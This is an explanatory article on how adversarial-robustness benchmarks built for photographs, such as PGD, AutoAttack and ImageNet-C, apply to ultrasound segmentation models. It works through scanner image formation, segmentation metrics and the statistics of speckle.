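# Testing the adversarial robustness of ultrasound segmentation models: why methods built for photographs may not carry over

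## How is an ultrasound image made, and what does an adversarial test of a segmentation model do?

An ultrasound segmentation model is a neural network that marks which pixels of an ultrasound image belong to a particular organ or lesion. The marked pixels form a mask, and software uses the mask's outline to calculate lengths, areas and volumes. Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, describe segmentation as the basis for automated fetal measurements and estimates of how well the heart pumps. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep producing the right outline when someone deliberately changes the image to make it fail.

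An adversarial test of a segmentation model alters an image slightly and checks how much the model's outline changes. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) reports such a test on 31 images of thyroid nodules, which are lumps in the gland at the front of the neck. The model did fairly well on the original images, where its outlines had an average overlap of 0.76 with the radiologist's. The attack reduced that overlap to 0.47, though the altered images still scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. A generic attack that changes single pixels and is not designed for ultrasound lowered the overlap by only 0.01 with the same number of tries, so a tester who ran only that attack would have passed the model.

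A test designed for photographs might miss the problem or misjudge its size because it works on finished pixels. In ultrasound, a long chain of physics and signal processing produces each pixel, and much of what can plausibly go wrong with the image goes wrong before the pixels are formed.

### From pulse to picture

Göbl, Navab and Hennersperger (2017), in *SUPRA*, describe each step of making an image with their open-source ultrasound software. The probe holds a row of small piezoelectric elements (128 in the linear probes they compared), which turn voltage into vibration and vibration back into voltage. The scanner sends these elements timed signals that make them emit a short burst of sound, here at about 7 MHz, into the tissue. Structures in the tissue scatter some of the sound back, and each element records the echoes separately.

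An echo from a point reaches the nearer elements first. For each point, the scanner calculates the delays from the geometry, shifts the recordings to compensate, and adds them together, so that echoes from that point reinforce one another and echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. This step, called receive beamforming, produces radio-frequency (RF) data, which consists of one rapidly oscillating signal per scan line. According to *Compressed Ultrasound Imaging* (2021), most commercial scanners do everything up to this sum in hardware and export only RF data or the finished image.

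An RF signal has roughly this form:

s(t) = A(t) · cos(2πf₀t + φ(t))

Here f₀ is the pulse frequency, A(t) is the envelope, meaning the strength of the echo, and φ(t) is the echo phase, which says where in its cycle the wave stands. Users want to see echo strength, so the scanner keeps A(t) and throws the rest away. Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, who built liver images from RF data themselves, did this with the Hilbert transform. It supplies a copy of the signal shifted by a quarter of a cycle; square both, add them, take the root, and A(t) comes out. **This is where the echo phase leaves the chain**, and nothing downstream can restore it. Its effect stays behind as speckle, the grain that appears where unresolved echoes have interfered. (A finished image has a phase of its own, the Fourier phase,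 which is a different quantity.)

Tissue absorbs sound, so deep echoes come back weak. Byra and colleagues corrected for a loss of 0.9 decibels (dB) per centimetre per megahertz. At the 2.5 MHz they used, an echo from 10 cm deep loses 45 dB over its 20 cm round trip, and every 20 dB is a tenfold drop in amplitude. Without a correction for this loss, called attenuation compensation, the lower part of the image would be black.

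Then comes log compression, which squeezes a wide range of echo strengths into a few shades of grey. The textbook version replaces an envelope value Y with

Z = 20 · log₁₀(Y / Yₘₐₓ)

Byra and colleagues clipped the result to the range from 10 to 55 dB and mapped it to 8 bits, or 256 grey levels. If the mapping is linear, each decibel spans about 5.7 grey levels. Doubling an echo's amplitude adds about 6 dB, which raises the grey value by about 34 levels whether the echo was faint or strong. A fixed step in grey therefore corresponds to a fixed ratio of echo amplitudes.

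Scan conversion maps the scan lines to their positions in space. Lines from a curved probe fan out, and the scanner fills the pixels between them by interpolation, so neighbouring pixels are not independent measurements. Göbl and colleagues apply log compression before interpolation, while Byra and colleagues interpolate first. The order affects the pixel values. For a pixel halfway between echoes of amplitude 1 and 100, averaging the amplitudes and then taking the logarithm gives 34 dB, while averaging the logarithms gives 20 dB. The difference is largest at sharp edges, where segmentation outlines are drawn.

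Commercial scanners also apply their own filters. For example, the clinical system that Göbl and colleagues used for comparison applied speckle reduction after scan conversion. Smith and Raza (2026), in *Compression Hurts, Pooling Helps*, write that the exact sequence depends on the vendor and the settings, that vendors' documentation usually omits key details, and that the settings are not stored with the scan. The last claim is slightly overstated, since Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic optimization of ultrasound grayscale imaging presets*, recovered a good deal of this information, such as probe type and frequency, from file headers and from text on the images. However, a label such as "dynamic range 51" does not give the compression curve.

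The compression curve is also hard to estimate from the image. Smith and Raza calculate that, for a single uniform patch, the smallest achievable variance of an unbiased estimate of echo strength is about 35 times as large when the contrast of the compression is unknown. A tester who has only stored images cannot accurately reverse the processing, change something at the RF stage and process the result again.

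The last step is to resize the image for the network. Dietrich and McShannon shrank their images from 802 × 1054 pixels to 256 × 256, so each input pixel represents about 13 pixels on the scanner's screen.

Operators can reach into this chain at several points, and Dudink, Steggerda and colleagues (2020), in *State-of-the-art neonatal cerebral ultrasound*, explain the controls:

- Frequency, focus, depth and output power shape the acquisition itself.
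- Gain amplifies all echoes by the same factor, and time gain compensation amplifies deeper ones more.
- Dynamic range sets how many decibels the grey scale has to cover.

Long and colleagues treat depth, gain, frequency and focus as settings that may change often during an examination, and dynamic range and the grey map (the curve that converts decibels to grey levels) as settings that change less often. Most of the acquisition settings are fixed once the scan is done.

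### Scoring an outline

To score a mask, compare it with a reference mask, usually one that a radiologist drew. Count the pixels that both masks include (true positives, TP), those that only the model marked (false positives, FP) and those that only the radiologist marked (false negatives, FN). Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Medical Ultrasound Image and Video Segmentation Methods*, give the standard formulas:

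- Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose the reference is a 10-by-10-pixel square. The model misses the two leftmost columns, gets the other 80 pixels right, and marks one stray pixel 30 pixels to the right of the square. Then TP = 80, FP = 1 and FN = 20. Dice is 160/181, or 0.88. Precision is 80/81, or 0.99, because nearly everything the model marked is nodule. Recall is 80/100, or 0.80, because the model missed a fifth of the nodule.

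The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart the two outlines are. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. In the example it is 30 pixels, entirely because of the one stray pixel, which barely lowers the Dice score. The 95th-percentile version (HD95) ignores the largest 5% of the distances and is 2 pixels here, the width of the missing strip.

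HD95 is a distance, which Dietrich and McShannon report in pixels. Their resizing shrank one side of the image by a factor of 3.1 and the other by 4.1. If the scanner's own pixels were square, a 10-pixel error along the second side is about 30% longer in the patient's neck than a 10-pixel error along the first.

### Attack as optimisation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input image that someone has chosen in order to make the model's output wrong. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the search for one as a constrained optimisation problem. For a grey-scale image x with brightness between 0 and 1, it looks like this:

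maximise over δ: Σₐ L( f(x + δ)ₐ , yₐ )

subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ xₐ + δₐ ≤ 1 for every pixel a

The attacker adds the perturbation δ, a second image, to the original image x. The model's prediction at pixel a is then f(x + δ)ₐ, and the correct label there is yₐ (nodule or background). The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The perturbation budget is ε, and the last condition keeps x + δ a valid image.

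Attacking a segmentation model is harder than attacking a classifier because the loss is summed over many pixels, each with its own prediction, while a classifier makes only one prediction per image. Croce and colleagues show that under cross-entropy, the pixels the model already gets wrong influence the search most, so the attack can keep working on those while correct pixels stay correct. They got stronger attacks from losses that give the misclassified pixels less weight or ignore them. If a tester uses a weak attack, a fragile model can appear robust.

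Testers commonly set or describe the budget with two norms. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every pixel of a 256 × 256 image by 0.02 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.02 and an L2 norm of 5.12, while changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 for both. Testers often also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

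None of these measures takes account of how the image was made. One of the L-infinity budgets that Croce and colleagues use for photographs is 8/255, or eight grey levels. At 5.7 grey levels per decibel, raising the gain by 1.5 decibels shifts every unclipped pixel by more than eight levels, although the picture only looks slightly brighter. A test limited to this budget would therefore exclude an everyday gain adjustment.

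Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the model's internals. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, changes the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, trims the result to stay within the budget, and repeats. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Byra and colleagues estimated how the loss changes with a processing setting by raising the setting slightly, then lowering it, and comparing the losses. Dietrich and McShannon gave their attacker less information, only a yes-or-no mask, so the attack tried random variations and kept the one that lowered the Dice coefficient most.

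A corruption is a change that mimics ordinary degradation, such as noise or blur, and that nobody has chosen against the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast in two formulas, here for a classifier f:

- Corruption robustness: the average, over corruptions c as often as they occur in practice, of P( f(c(x)) = y )
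- Adversarial robustness: the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Corruption robustness is a model's average performance under random disturbances, while adversarial robustness is its worst performance under any perturbation within a small budget b. For segmentation, performance is measured by the Dice coefficient instead of the probability of a correct answer. The same physical disturbance can be used in either test. Speckle-like noise from a single random draw is a corruption, but if the tester draws the noise 500 times and keeps the draw that spoils the outline most, that draw is an adversarial perturbation.

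### Who would change a clinical image?

Dietrich and McShannon list some ways an attacker could query a model. If a cloud service accepts uploaded scans and returns masks, anyone with an account can query its model, even if the account has few privileges. If the service is open to the public, anyone can. Hospital image archives with built-in AI modules may allow the same thing indirectly. These routes are plausible, but Dietrich and McShannon report no incidents. Querying the model would also not be enough to harm a patient, because the attacker would still have to get the altered image into that patient's examination.

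Images can also change by accident, which requires no such access. In the study by Long and colleagues, a team at the Mayo Clinic changed the abdominal presets on one scanner model because radiologists preferred the look of images from a rival machine. They cut the dynamic range setting from 69 to 51, increased speckle reduction and chose a different grey map. Contrast rose from 5.2 to 6.6 grey levels per decibel, and over the next 120 days sonographers took 78% of 1,343 images with the new presets. A segmentation model running in that department would have received a different kind of image from one week to the next. Changing scanner settings is not unusual. *Optimizing US for HCC surveillance*, a guide to ultrasound screening for liver cancer, encourages operators to adjust the scanner for each patient.

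Byra and colleagues warn that changes in scanner settings could accidentally produce disturbances like the ones they designed. More broadly, Kumar and Blaivas write that models trained on one vendor's machines frequently lose several percentage points of AUC, a measure of diagnostic accuracy, on images from another maker's machines or from handheld devices. That figure measures diagnosis rather than segmentation, so it shows only that differences between devices are large enough to affect a network's performance.

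Searching for the worst case can be useful even if accidents are the main worry, because random noise can understate how much two models differ in robustness. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) offers some evidence from brain MRI. Two segmentation networks had nearly the same Dice score on clean scans, 86.1% and 86.2%. Random noise lowered one network's score by 1% and the other's by 10%. Under adversarial perturbations with about the same SSIM as the noise, the gap between the two grew to 21%. The noise test also identified the weaker network, but it showed a difference less than half as large. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test set had only five or six scans, none of them ultrasound.

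## What do robustness benchmarks for photographs take for granted?

Computer-vision researchers measure robustness with two kinds of benchmark. Attack benchmarks search for the worst image within a norm bound, while corruption benchmarks apply a fixed list of disturbances, such as blur and noise. Both were developed around photographs. Anyone who tests an ultrasound model will probably start from one of them, since the code is public and there are published results to compare with.

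### Searching for the worst image

The basic search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It works like this:

1. Add a random value between −ε and +ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
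4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection. Trim values that fall outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ]

For a pixel with grey level 100, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, the random start might be 103. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts the last value back to 108.

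Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

In practice, a carelessly run PGD often does much worse. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. For one published model, dividing the network's raw class scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work much better.

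Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, and the fourth is a black-box attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein retested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases AutoAttack found lower robustness than originally reported. For 13 models, the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

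AutoAttack does not transfer directly to a model that only separates nodule from background. One of its losses divides by the gap between the highest class score and scores ranked third or lower, which don't exist when there are only two classes.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It fixes the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for small photographs and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The organisers rerun the evaluation of each model. They exclude models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside the prediction, because these can make an attack fail without making the model robust. Every score is an upper bound on the true robustness, since a better attack could lower it. The organisers therefore invite adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence,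 and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, for ImageNet classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. Eleven of them scored 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The choice of attack can also change a ranking. One network was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% against 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%).

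### Why segmentation needs its own loss

Under cross-entropy, pixels the model already gets wrong dominate the search, as the previous section mentioned. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, the gradient of the loss with respect to that label's raw score has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 for a pixel that is confidently right (p = 0.99) and 0.99 for one that is confidently wrong (p = 0.01). The gradient is therefore 99 times larger for the pixel that no longer needs attacking, before it is propagated back through the rest of the network.

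Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into a part for correct pixels and a part for wrong ones:

L = (1 − λ) · L(correct) + λ · L(wrong), with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is 0, so only correct pixels count, and by the end the two parts have nearly equal weight. Ignoring the wrong pixels throughout does not work well, because some of them become correct again.

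In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) object that this all-or-nothing weighting treats a pixel at p = 0.51 differently from one at p = 0.49, although the model is almost equally unsure about both. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. With two classes, that weight is 0.99 at p = 0.9, 0.71 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1, so a pixel loses influence gradually as the attack succeeds on it.

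The segmentation ensemble SEA, by Croce and colleagues, runs an attack with each of three losses for 300 steps and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Each run starts with twice the permitted perturbation budget and shrinks it in stages, which helps the search avoid getting stuck. On one model trained on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, with a budget of only 1/255, CosPGD left 18.3% of pixels correctly classified, SegPGD 9.9% and SEA 0.8%.

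One of SEA's losses is especially relevant to small lesions because it gives pixels of rare classes more weight and targets intersection over union (IoU). IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN) and always ranks two masks in the same order as Dice. If a nodule fills 5% of an image, an attack that erases the whole mask only lowers pixel accuracy to 95%, but Dice falls to zero. An attack that maximises the number of wrong pixels may therefore focus on the background and fail to erase the nodule. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that training on attacked images protected large objects more than small ones in one group of models.

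SEA has no black-box component, so a defence that hides its gradients could make a model look more robust than it is. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the pixels where the model is least confident and spread the perturbation to more confident ones. They report stronger attacks than existing methods, so no current attack should be treated as the final measure of robustness.

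The broadest comparison is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tests 76 trained segmentation models on four photographic datasets with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely, so they could not be ranked. Under L2 budgets the models differed, and those that performed better on clean images also tended to be more robust. The benchmark uses 20 attack steps and leaves out SEA. This is reasonable for its intended purpose of comparing models with one another, but the scores probably overstate how robust each model is.

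### A fixed list of corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. The benchmark does not search for corruptions that make a model fail.

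Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

Corruption error = (model's error rates summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates summed over five severities)

The main score is the average over the 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later ResNet-50 improves on this with 76.7. However, ResNet-50 was also better on clean photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far accuracy dropped from its clean level, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. The same ambiguity would arise in ultrasound. A model whose Dice falls from 0.90 to 0.72 still scores higher on corrupted images than one whose Dice falls from 0.72 to 0.70, even though it is less stable.

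SemSegBench applies the same 15 corruption types to segmentation and records each model's worst result at a given severity. It reports that results on these synthetic corruptions closely tracked results under real adverse conditions. This is good evidence for the method, but the real conditions were those of driving scenes. Resistance to corruptions was also only loosely linked to resistance to L2 attacks, so a tester cannot infer one from the other.

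### The assumptions, and where ultrasound breaks them

Both kinds of benchmark help prevent misleading results. Researchers used to tune the attacks that tested their own defences, and a weak attack made a defence look good. AutoAttack leaves little to tune, and RobustBench's organisers check the results independently. With ImageNet-C, everyone uses the same images and researchers are told not to train on its corruptions, which makes it harder to pick flattering tests. An ultrasound team that invents its own attack, budget and test set loses these safeguards, and nobody can compare its results with other teams'. Changing the benchmarks is therefore justified only where specific assumptions behind them fail for ultrasound.

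Robustness benchmarks for photographs assume that a change with a small norm is invisible. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left better measures of it to future research. The L-infinity norm treats a change of eight grey levels the same anywhere in the image. A radiologist might well overlook a change of that size in grainy tissue but notice it in the black interior of a cyst.

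The bound also lets each pixel vary independently, which makes a checkerboard of +8 and −8 as acceptable as a uniform shift of +8. Neighbouring pixels in an ultrasound image are not independent measurements, so a scanner cannot ordinarily produce a checkerboard with one-pixel squares. Independence is a correct assumption for an attacker who edits the stored file and can set every pixel separately, but not for an operator turning a knob or for interference that enters before the image is formed.

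These benchmarks also assume that every image within the bound is a fair test and every image outside it is not. RobustBench uses bounds small enough that the correct label should stay the same, but that does not mean a scanner could have produced the image. The everyday gain adjustment from the previous section also lies outside the 8/255 bound. The RobustBench paper calls robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient", but in ultrasound it may not even be necessary if the only realistic threat is accidental.

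All the formulas use a single correct answer, y. That causes little trouble when labelling whether a photograph shows a dog, but an outline on an ultrasound image is somebody's judgement of where an edge runs. If one reader outlines a round nodule with a radius of 20 pixels and another draws the edge one pixel further out all the way round, the Dice score between their outlines is 0.95, even without an attack. A severe corruption can also hide the edge, and then the original mask may no longer be the right answer for the corrupted image.

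Finally, a corruption benchmark assumes that its list of corruptions matches those the sensor produces. The middle column below gives the photographic cause or effect that Hendrycks and Dietterich name. The right-hand column is inferred from how a scanner forms an image, not taken from a published mapping.

| ImageNet-C type | In photographs | Counterpart in ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Altered: electronic noise enters before envelope detection and log compression, and depth correction amplifies it in deep tissue |
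| Shot noise | Light arrives in discrete units | Altered: no photons to count, though the echo signal has its own grain |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Altered: possible in a damaged file, but electrical interference tends to form lines or bands |
| Defocus blur | Image out of focus | Yes: the beam widens away from its focal depth, so the blur is mainly sideways |
| Frosted glass blur | Frosted windows | Altered: uneven tissue layers distort the sound wave before the image exists |
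| Motion blur | Fast camera movement | Altered: averaging of frames blurs, while line-by-line scanning skews |
| Zoom blur | Camera moves rapidly towards the object | No |
| Snow | Snowfall | No |
| Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | No |
| Fog | Fog | No, although stray echoes can lay a haze over dark areas |
| Brightness | Daylight intensity | Yes: gain |
| Contrast | Lighting and object colour | Yes: dynamic range and grey map |
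| Elastic transformation | Small regions stretch or shrink | Altered: probe pressure deforms tissue, and the reference mask has to move with it |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | Yes: resizing during export or before the network |
| JPEG compression | Lossy storage | Yes: lossy storage or export |

By this count, five types carry over to ultrasound, six carry over in altered form and four do not carry over. Those four would make up more than a quarter of an average over all 15. They could distort the score more under SemSegBench's worst-case rule, since a model's entire score might come from its performance in snow. The list also omits acoustic shadows, the dark bands behind structures that block sound.

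The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes another criticism, that benchmarks like ImageNet-C give a model no prior knowledge of a corruption, even when it encounters the same one repeatedly. A hospital department often uses the same few scanners every day, so a model could reasonably adapt to their characteristics, and a test that forbids this may underrate the model.

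ImageNet-C includes an extra corruption called speckle noise, whose name suggests it would suit ultrasound. The noise it adds tends to be larger where the pixel is brighter. That would suit echo amplitudes, where a random factor n multiplies the amplitude Y. But a B-mode image shows the logarithm of the amplitude, and log(Y · n) = log Y + log n. The random term log n does not depend on Y, so apart from clipping, the disturbance in grey levels is equally large in bright and dark tissue. Applied to a finished ultrasound image, ImageNet-C's speckle noise would therefore disturb bright tissue too much relative to dark tissue.

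## How does speckle change what counts as a small perturbation?

Speckle is a random-looking disturbance in ultrasound images that makes neighbouring patches of the same tissue differ in brightness, often by more than a photographic benchmark allows an attacker to change them. Testers can therefore judge the size of a perturbation against speckle, but comparing amplitudes alone would mislead them.

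### How echoes add up to grain

Goodman (2020), in *Speckle phenomena in optics*, traces the term "speckle" to the early 1960s, when researchers pointed the first commercial continuous-wave lasers at paper or a laboratory wall and saw a fine grain in the reflected light. Such surfaces are rough on the scale of a wavelength, so many reflections reach the eye out of step and interfere. Burckhardt (1978), in *Speckle in ultrasound B-mode scans*, analysed the corresponding grain in ultrasound.

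A scanner cannot separate scatterers that lie very close together. All the scatterers within a small volume, called the resolution cell, contribute to a single echo value. Each contribution can be drawn as an arrow, or phasor, whose length is the strength of the echo and whose angle is its phase. The scanner receives the sum of the arrows, which Goodman writes as

A · e^(iθ) = (1/√N) · Σₙ aₙ · e^(iφₙ)

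Here aₙ and φₙ are the strength and phase of the nth echo, N is the number of scatterers, and A, the length of the resulting arrow, is the envelope. The factor 1/√N stops the sum from growing without limit as N rises.

The angles are effectively random because they depend on tiny differences in depth. Sound at 7 MHz has a wavelength of about 0.22 mm in soft tissue. If a scatterer lies 0.055 mm deeper than its neighbour, its echo travels half a wavelength further and the two cancel. The distribution of A then follows in three steps:

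1. Split every arrow into a horizontal and a vertical part. The horizontal parts add up to x and the vertical parts to y, and each sum consists of many independent terms that average zero.
2. By the central limit theorem, x and y are approximately Gaussian. They have the same variance, σ².
3. The envelope is A = √(x² + y²), which follows the Rayleigh distribution, p(A) = (A/σ²) · exp(−A²/2σ²).

The mean of this distribution is 1.25σ and its standard deviation is 0.655σ, so their ratio is √(π/(4 − π)), or 1.91, for any σ. Tissue that scatters more strongly has a higher mean and a proportionally larger spread. Ultrasound researchers call speckle "fully developed" when enough scatterers share each cell for this ratio to hold.

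### Where the Rayleigh model fails

Tuthill, Sperry and Parker (1988), in *Deviations from Rayleigh Statistics in Ultrasonic Speckle*, simulated echoes of a 2.5 MHz pulse from randomly placed reflectors and measured the same ratio under different conditions.

| Simulated condition | Mean / standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Two scatterers per pulse width | 1.47 |
| Five or more scatterers per pulse width | 1.9 ± 0.1 |
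| Dense scatterers plus a few strong ones | 1.64 |
| Dense scatterers, envelope smoothed with a 1 MHz low-pass filter | 2.39 |

Two scatterers per pulse width produce too few echoes for the central limit theorem to apply. A few strong reflectors, such as small arteries, increase the spread more than the mean, which lowers the ratio of mean to spread. But strong reflectors spaced regularly, close to a whole number of wavelengths apart, produce echoes that reinforce one another, and the ratio rises above 1.9. Smoothing also raises the ratio, because it lowers the peaks and fills the valleys. A vendor's speckle filter should do the same, although Tuthill and colleagues did not test one.

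In a real liver scan, they found a ratio of 2.71 in the log-compressed image and 1.53 after reversing the compression with calibration data. They attributed the remaining gap between 1.53 and 1.91 to a few strong reflectors in the region.

Sources differ on how many scatterers are enough. Tuthill and colleagues require at least five per pulse width, while *Basic concept and clinical applications of quantitative ultrasound (QUS) technologies* gives ten or more per resolution cell. These figures count different volumes, so they may be compatible. It is less certain that real organs meet either condition. *The first order statistics of backscatter from the fractal* reports that the distribution of echoes from the liver and other soft tissues has been studied intensely for years, with several competing models. The Rayleigh figures below are therefore best read as a baseline for uniform tissue.

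### From echo strength to grey levels

*Null-Space Diffusion Restoration with Adaptive Uncertainty-Guided Fusion for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction* (Lee and Choi, 2026) models speckle as a random factor that multiplies the envelope. Log compression turns this factor into an added term, as it does the noise factor n in the previous section, and the term is equally large in bright and dark tissue. If one tissue returns echoes twice as strong as another, its grey values are 6 dB higher but have the same spread.

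The size of that spread follows from the Rayleigh distribution. The square of a Rayleigh variable has an exponential distribution, and the natural logarithm of an exponential variable has a standard deviation of π/√6. Taking the square root halves this to π/√24, or 0.641. One unit of natural logarithm corresponds to 8.686 dB of amplitude, so the standard deviation of log-compressed speckle is

8.686 × 0.641 = 5.57 dB

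Lee and Choi use a display range of 60 dB. If that range is spread evenly over 255 steps, each decibel takes up 4.25 grey levels, and speckle has a standard deviation of about 24 levels. The common attack budget of 8/255 corresponds to 1.9 dB, about a third of speckle's standard deviation.

Suppose a scanner images the same uniform tissue twice, with independent speckle each time. The two values at a given pixel differ by 7.9 dB (root mean square), or 33 grey levels. The difference exceeds eight levels at about 79% of pixels. The second scan would therefore fall outside an L-infinity budget of 8/255 around the first, although both show the same tissue.

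These grey-level figures depend on the display settings. With the 45 dB range that Byra and colleagues used for their liver images, the speckle has a standard deviation of about 32 levels. When the Mayo Clinic team raised the contrast of its presets, the change in the echoes that corresponds to eight levels fell from 1.5 dB to 1.2 dB. A perturbation budget reported only as "8/255" therefore doesn't specify how large a change in the echoes it allows.

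The distribution is also lopsided. Relative to the average echo intensity, 90% of log-compressed speckle values lie between −12.9 dB and +4.8 dB, so dark specks fall further below the average than bright specks rise above it. Radar images contain speckle of the same mathematical kind, and *MuLoG, or How to apply Gaussian denoisers to multi-channel SAR speckle reduction?* (2017) notes that the logarithm of this speckle does not average zero. For Rayleigh speckle the average is −2.5 dB, which is about 11 grey levels darker on a 60 dB display. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to a finished image therefore reproduces neither the deep dark specks nor the shift in the average.

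When speckle is only partly developed, the spread can be larger. Dutt and Greenleaf (1996), in *Statistics of the log-compressed echo envelope*, analysed this case with the K distribution, which also lets the local echo intensity vary at random. If that intensity follows an exponential distribution, the standard deviation rises from 5.57 dB to 7.9 dB.

Speckle has a smaller spread in very dark regions. Smith and Raza model compression as a · log(1 + σX) + b, where X is standard Rayleigh speckle and σ is now the echo strength relative to a small offset inside the logarithm. The spread is constant for strong echoes, where the 1 hardly matters, but shrinks with the signal for weak echoes, where the curve is almost straight. At σ = 0.1 the spread is about 0.5 dB, or two grey levels on a 60 dB display. A change of eight levels is about four times that spread, which supports the earlier guess that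 a radiologist would notice it more easily inside a cyst than in grainy tissue.

### What reaches the network

The figure of 24 levels applies to unfiltered speckle at the scanner's own resolution. Smoothing and resizing both reduce it. Dietrich and McShannon's resizing replaced every 13 or so screen pixels with one network pixel. If resizing averages the 13 values and they are independent, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √13, from 24 levels to fewer than 7. If a single speckle grain covers all 13 pixels, the standard deviation barely falls. The same budget of eight levels can therefore range from a third of the speckle's standard deviation to slightly more than it, depending on the image.

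It is better to measure speckle on the images the model receives. A tester can calculate the standard deviation of the grey values in a patch of uniform tissue. The documentation for Forest Neurotech's ultrasound software suggests patches of about 10 by 10 wavelengths, or 2.2 mm on each side at 7 MHz, away from boundaries. One such patch gives only a rough estimate. Even with simulated lines equivalent to 50 cm of tissue, Tuthill and colleagues got ratios of mean to standard deviation anywhere from 1.8 to 2.0 for speckle that was Rayleigh by construction.

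### A change can be smaller than the speckle and still show

Radiologists may be able to see some perturbations with amplitudes below 24 grey levels, because the eye combines information across pixels.

A uniform increase of eight levels across a whole nodule, or 1.9 dB, is small compared with the speckle variation of 5.57 dB at any single pixel. Over 100 independent speckle grains, however, the uncertainty in average brightness falls to 5.57/√100, or 0.56 dB, and the increase is more than three times as large. If the same eight levels are added at some pixels and subtracted at others at random, the average hardly changes. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

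The relevant count is the number of independent speckle grains, which is smaller than the number of pixels. A scanner spreads the echo from a single point into a small blob, called the point spread function. Neighbouring pixels therefore receive echoes from many of the same scatterers, so their speckle is correlated. According to *Blind Source Parameters for Performance Evaluation of Despeckling Filters*, a speckle grain is typically about as large as the point spread function, which changes with depth. A perturbation whose grain is the same size everywhere may therefore look wrong in part of the image, even if its amplitude is right.

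Independent pixel noise has, on average, equal power at all spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to pixel-by-pixel alternation. The point spread function removes the finest detail from speckle and leaves most of its power at lower frequencies. Two simple filters show how much this matters when independent noise and speckle both have a standard deviation of 24 levels, and the correlation between speckle pixels is 0.9 for neighbours and falls with distance along a Gaussian curve.

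- Averaging each 3-by-3 block reduces the independent noise to 8 levels, but the speckle only to 21.
- Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Boundary-Enhanced Generative Learning for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction*, estimate the speckle level in 3D scans with a Laplacian filter, which subtracts the average of a point's six neighbours from the point itself. With the same type of correlation in three dimensions, its response to independent noise is more than eight times its response to speckle of equal standard deviation.

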